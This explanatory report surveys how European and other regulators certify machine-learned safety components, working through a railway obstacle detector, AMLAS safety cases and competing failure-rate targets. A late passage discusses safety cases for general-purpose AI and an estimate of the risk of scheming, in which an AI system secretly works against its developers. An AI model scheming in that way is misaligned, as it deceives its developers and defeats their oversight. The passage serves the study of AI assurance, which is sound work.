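| Sector | Document | Status in December 2026 | Main test for a learned component |
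|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | Nothing above Level C; evidence about data, training and robustness |
| Aviation | EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | Draft | Limited criticality at first; no learning in service |
| Aviation | ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | A documented development process |
| Road | UN Regulation No. 157 (automated lane keeping) | In force | Avoid the collisions that a competent, careful driver would avoid |
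| Road | Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 (driverless vehicles) | In force | No unreasonable risk; 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour as an indication |
| Road | ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 | Voluntary | A safety argument with the developer's own targets |
| Industry | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance | Depends on how well existing methods fit the technology |
| Industry | Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Independent assessment of some learned safety components |
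| Industry | EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Law, with the duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Risk management, good data, human oversight, suitable accuracy |
| Rail | Regulation (EU) 402/2013 | In force | 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, if the applicant relies on a calculation |
| Nuclear | Regulators' common position | Guidance | The same as for conventional software |

### Aviation

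Aviation has the clearest limit. EASA will at first accept learned components only at Level C or below, according to Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning (March 2024). On a large airliner, Level C is for functions whose failure would be major but not hazardous or catastrophic, with a limit of 10⁻⁵ failures per flight hour. Components trained on unlabelled data can go no higher than Level D. EASA set these limits because it has little experience of such systems in operation and because there are no accepted ways yet to meet some of the objectives for the highest levels.

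Designers cannot avoid the limit by adding redundancy. With conventional equipment, they can sometimes give two independent items a lower level than the function they serve, because both must fail before anyone is in danger. EASA does not allow this for the items in a learned component. Taken literally, this rule also seems to exclude the design that the ASTM standard allows, a learned autopilot supervised by a Level A monitor, if the function requires Level A or B.

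The level required for a given severity of failure depends on the aircraft, though. According to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, a catastrophic failure requires Level A on a large passenger aircraft but may require only Level C on many small ones. EASA's limit might therefore allow a learned component whose failure would destroy a light aircraft.

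Because nobody can trace requirements to a network's weights, EASA asks for "learning assurance". The applicant must show that the data are correct and represent the conditions of use, and that the network performs well on data it has not seen and is robust in all foreseeable conditions. EASA also wants evidence that the operational design domain has no gaps. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes, each covering a small range of every parameter. The number of boxes soon becomes unmanageable, since ten parameters with five ranges each make 5¹⁰ boxes, or almost ten million. Testing one image per box would also reveal little about how often the network fails there.

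The Concept Paper is guidance, and EASA warns that following it does not guarantee approval. But EASA already applies its concept papers to real projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular design. It is also turning them into rules. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, appeared in November 2025 and covers systems that assist people or work with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not responded to them as of September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to each area of aviation.

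In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and does not allow it to learn in service. Developers would retrain a network offline and introduce the new version through a documented change process. They would also have to define performance indicators and watch for deviations once the system is in use.

A separate scale measures how much authority a system has. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems can act under a person's full oversight, and Level 3 systems act with little or no human involvement. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 03 that covers Level 3, including operations with nobody present. The head of training at a flight school told Halldale that EASA expects no Level 2 approvals before 2035, and no approvals before 2050 for systems that people cannot override. The European Cockpit Association,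 which represents pilots, opposes giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings with today's technology.

The industry standard that should explain how to comply is unfinished too. EUROCAE and the American body SAE are writing it together, under the names ED-324 and ARP6983. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes the standard's W-shaped process. In the first half, developers design and validate the model. In the second, they implement it on the aircraft's hardware and verify it there, relying heavily on DO-178C and the equivalent standard for electronics.

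*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) applies this process to a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. Earlier work on the estimator had followed only EASA's Concept Paper and had not set out detailed requirements for the learned component. The team needed these requirements for ED-324 so that it could verify the implementation against them. EUROCAE had hoped to publish ED-324 in the third quarter of 2026, but its *WG 114* page lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December.

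*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that researchers have fitted learned systems into the existing process up to Level C for a few uses, such as recognising runway signs. It also cites a review of certification methods that found none sufficient at every level of criticality. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* mentions several certification projects at EASA, including one for a system that detects other air traffic. The agency's AI programme manager thought EASA might certify that system early in 2026.

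In the United States, the FAA is still developing its guidance, according to Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which is frozen before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and favours starting with low-risk applications.

AI that helps build an aircraft may have to meet less demanding requirements than AI on board. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues that a software tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. An AI agent that writes proofs seems to meet this condition if a trusted checker verifies them.

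### Roads

Road regulators are more willing to let a machine make its own decisions. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane on motorways while the driver does something else. The car must avoid any collision that a competent and careful driver would avoid, and the regulation includes a model of that driver. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. A car at 100 km/h travels about 32 metres in that total time. The model gives testers a clear pass mark for each situation they try, but it does not limit how often the system may fail. UN negotiators have since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving, based on a safety case and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety.

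The closest thing to a required number is in Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which applies to vehicles that drive themselves without a driver. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, and the regulation offers 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indication. At an average of 25 mph, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with the 1.09 that RAND used for American drivers. To demonstrate it from driving alone, with 95% confidence, would take:

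3 ÷ 10⁻⁷ per hour = 30 million hours without a death

That is 750 million miles, almost three times all the driverless miles Waymo has recorded. In practice, a manufacturer would have to use other measures, which is allowed if it can show that they lead to no unreasonable risk.

Two voluntary documents help developers argue that an AI-controlled vehicle is safe. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the car industry's safety standards to learned components. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists the topics it must address, from sensor faults to maintenance. Neither document sets a failure rate that every vehicle must meet.

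### Factories and the AI Act

For industrial equipment, the main document on functional safety and AI is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report with no binding requirements. It divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. They are not enough for Class II, but developers can identify other methods that make up the difference. For Class III, no known set of methods is enough. The obstacle detector on the example train belongs in Class II if one accepts that tests and monitoring make up the difference, and in Class III if one does not, so the classification does not settle that disagreement.

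The EU's new Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. This clearly covers a network that keeps learning on the factory floor, but it is more debatable whether it covers one whose weights are frozen before sale.

The EU AI Act's wider duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the European Commission has recognised the first supporting standard, EN 18286. Companies that follow it are legally presumed to meet the Act's quality management requirements. The standard covers how a company organises its work, so a certificate of compliance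 would not show how often its product fails.

Most of these duties will not apply directly to aircraft, cars or trains. The Act leaves these machines under their own safety laws, and legislators and agencies have to add its requirements to those laws. EASA is doing this for aviation with NPA 2025-07.

### Trains

European rail law, in Regulation 402/2013 as amended, lets a company justify a new electronic function by calculating its failure rate. The limit is 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour if a failure could directly cause an accident that kills people and affects many, and 10⁻⁷ if the accident would typically affect very few people and kill at least one. If the obstacle detector could miss a person on the track, the limit would presumably be 10⁻⁷. If it could miss a lorry on a level crossing, the train might derail, so the limit would be 10⁻⁹. Companies can also follow an established code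 of practice or match a comparable existing system, but that is difficult for a function that drivers have always performed.

Germany's safe.trAIn project worked from January 2022 to March 2025 on how to produce safety evidence for a driverless regional train. Its partners included Siemens, the assessor TÜV Rheinland and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS. *safe.trAIn Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, the final report from another partner, Otto von Guericke Universität Magdeburg, finds that IEC 61508 and the railway standard EN 50129 are hard to apply to AI, and that there are no standardised methods for testing it. The report gives non-determinism, probabilistic models and development from data as the reasons. Non-determinism is the least convincing, since a trained detector with fixed weights can be deterministic.

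The project developed a reference system and a simulated railway in which to test it. The Magdeburg team worked on ways to recognise images unlike the training data, and on alternative paths through the system that take over when the network is too uncertain. It wrote software that reads a digital description of the operating conditions and helps analyse how well the tests cover them. The team also linked each of its measurements of robustness and uncertainty to the claims it supports in the safety argument. This work led to two published specifications, DIN SPEC 99002 on terminology and DIN SPEC 99004 on the continuous development of safety-critical AI. These methods and specifications are useful for making a case to a regulator, but none of them amounts to approval of a train.

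KI-LOK, another German project, whose partners included Hitachi Rail, separated the network more strictly from the software around it. Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach (2024), in *KI-LOK Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb*, conclude that correct obstacle detection has no mathematical description. They therefore applied the B method, which was used for Paris metro line 14, only to the surrounding software, including the decision to brake. Their model treats the network as a black box, and they would certify the network on tests and robustness alone. This division is sensible, but connecting the two parts still caused some trouble. For example, the conventional software may be programmed to expect a platform at a certain place, and someone has to decide what happens if the network does not report one.

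### Reactors

Nuclear regulators have made no special arrangements for AI. The 2026 edition of the common position by the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software states that its existing positions "remain applicable" to machine learning. Its definition of software includes all data that determine how the computer calculates, so a neural network's trained weights presumably count.

A licensee that wanted a neural network in a reactor's safety system would need evidence about the product, the development process and the competence of the staff. It would also have to agree with the regulator at the start of the project on how to demonstrate safety. This rule seems especially good for learned components, because developers who choose the tests afterwards can pick ones their network passes. The task force describes its document as a technical agreement among experts, not a standard or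 a regulation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes it as a reference but does not endorse it for regulatory use.

### A safety case for the obstacle detector

When nobody can calculate a credible failure rate, the usual alternative is a safety case. Engineers start with a claim, such as "the detector is safe enough for this line", and divide it into narrower claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. They often draw the result as a tree. If a test turns out to be flawed, a reader can follow the branches up to the claims that relied on it.

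The University of York's AMLAS method provides such a structure for learned components. Hawkins and colleagues published it in 2021, and Otto von Guericke Universität Magdeburg lists it as a foundation for safety cases in its report on safe.trAIn. The method has six stages. For the obstacle detector, they might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Stage | Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
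|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The detector must report anyone on the track in time for the train to stop | Hazard analysis and braking calculations for the whole train | The analysis may have missed a hazard, such as someone about to step onto the track |
| Requirements | Finding a person 700 metres away in six frames out of ten is enough, in all listed weather and light | Simulated journeys with a detector that only just meets this requirement | The list may be incomplete |
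| Data | The images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Image counts for each set of conditions; a second team's check of the labels | Nobody can collect every kind of person and posture |
| Training | The network meets the requirements on the developers' own test images | Records of design choices and results | The developers may have tuned the network to those images |
| Verification | The network meets them on images the developers have never seen | Independent tests; proofs about small changes to an image | The tests contain few rare situations |
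| Deployment | The network still meets them on the train | Tests with the train's cameras and computer; a monitor for unfamiliar conditions | Cameras age and the surroundings change |

Suppose that, for the verification stage, an independent team films 3,000 different people on a test track and the network detects all of them. By the zero-failure formula, this supports a claim that the network misses fewer than one person in 1,000. An assessor notices that all 3,000 were adult volunteers standing or walking, so the evidence doesn't cover children or people who have fallen. The developers could film more people, add a lidar that detects any object of a certain height, or narrow the claim to upright adults. If they narrow the claim, the safety argument that relies on it fails, because the train also has to stop for children.

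The main advantage of a safety case is that it exposes problems like this one, which a single failure rate would have hidden. But AMLAS doesn't provide a way to decide whether missing one person in 1,000 is acceptable, so the acceptable rate has to come from outside the method.

### How safety arguments go wrong

A safety case can be complete, well organised and wrong. The system on the Cambrian line had one, and an independent assessor had examined it. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby apply experience from critical systems engineering to AI. They worry that AI developers draw the system's boundary too narrowly, say too little about which risks are tolerable, and lack theories that connect their evidence to how the system will behave. They add that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that applying everyday methods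 more extensively does not make them rigorous enough.

A safety case for the train that covered only the neural network would leave out problems such as a dirty lens, a late brake command, or a controller sending the train into fog that the detector was not meant to handle. A more serious problem is the lack of theory. Engineers understand why a proof about a sorting program holds for a list of any length, but they have no comparable explanation of why a network that detected 3,000 people will detect the next one.

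People who argue that a system is safe may stop looking for reasons why it isn't. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises this risk of motivated reasoning, although the researcher Joshua Clymer argues there that safety cases mostly help by making people think more clearly. For example, they draw attention to problems that are too rare to appear in an evaluation but common enough to occur in use. An assessor whose job is to attack the safety case can reduce motivated reasoning.

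The method has harder problems with highly capable, general-purpose AI, for which Feakins and colleagues and others have been debating how to write safety cases. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines one for a system that developers train through debate, with the aim of making it honest. The argument depends on four claims:

- The system has become good at debating.
- A system that is good at debating is mostly honest.
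- It will not become much less honest in use.
- Its users can tolerate some errors.

Developers could test the claim about debating skill fairly directly. The link from skill to honesty is a scientific hypothesis, and documentation cannot replace the research needed to establish it. The sketch lists open problems that researchers would have to solve before the argument could be compelling.

*AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety* estimates how far such a case might fall short. One concern is scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers. Even if the evidence turned out quite favourable, which the author considers about 15% likely, the estimated probability of scheming would still be around 3%. Reaching a 0.25% risk of existential catastrophe would then take further evidence that is 13 times more likely to appear if the system is safe than if it is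 not:

(0.03 ÷ 0.97) ÷ 13 ≈ 0.0024

These inputs are one person's judgements, so the result is only as reliable as they are. It still shows why a careful argument may end with a risk that no aviation regulator would accept. The obstacle detector is much easier to assess. An assessor has to worry only about whether it recognises what is in front of the train, because it does not make plans that it could hide.

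### Choosing a target

The strictest option is to hold AI to the same failure-rate target as conventional software. EASA says that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations", and the European Cockpit Association wants AI certified to the same standards as any other system. The best argument for this is that a person hit by a train is hurt just as badly whichever kind of software failed. A lower standard for AI would also reward manufacturers for replacing programs that engineers can check with networks that they can't. This argument would be decisive against using a learned program to enforce the train's speed limit, because a conventional program already does this to SIL 4.

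The case for a strict failure-rate target is weaker for lookout duty, where there is no conventional program for the AI to match and there was never such a target. Rejecting every detector that cannot demonstrate 10⁻⁸ failures per hour would leave the job to human drivers, even if they miss more people than the detectors do.

Supporters of parity with a competent human argue that if a detector misses fewer people than drivers do, using it saves lives, and waiting for a better one means more deaths. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes this approach, aiming for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Parity is also feasible to test. But an average can hide increased danger to one group, since a detector could halve total deaths and still kill more track workers than drivers did. Parity on average also doesn't account for defects that all the trains share.

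The remaining option is for a regulator to set a failure probability. Levy and Perl argue that AI rules lack verifiable thresholds of the kind aviation has. Setting one would improve accountability, because a public body would have to state how much risk it accepts and every developer would face the same test. However, their comparison is too generous to aviation, which does not hold its software to a measured failure rate either. If a regulator copied aviation's figures without its established practices, developers could meet the target only in their documentation.

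The choice makes an enormous difference to the amount of evidence. Suppose the train meets a person on the track every 100 hours, and that attentive drivers miss one in 200 of the people they could have seen in time (both figures are invented):

| Target | People the detector may miss | Different people it must find without a miss, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit of SIL 4, 10⁻⁸ per hour | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
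| EU rail limit for accidents affecting few people, 10⁻⁷ per hour | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Parity with attentive drivers | 1 in 200 | 600 |

A project could film 600 people in a few weeks, but it could never film three million.

The most workable policy probably depends on what the AI replaces. If it replaces conventional software, it should meet the same failure-rate target. If it replaces a person, the regulator could measure how often alert, competent people fail, set a stricter limit for the AI, and lower that limit as evidence from service accumulates. Britain's ALARP rule, which requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, would push the limit down too. The regulator would also need separate limits for children, track workers and people lying on the line, so that a good average could not offset poor performance on a group the network rarely encounters.
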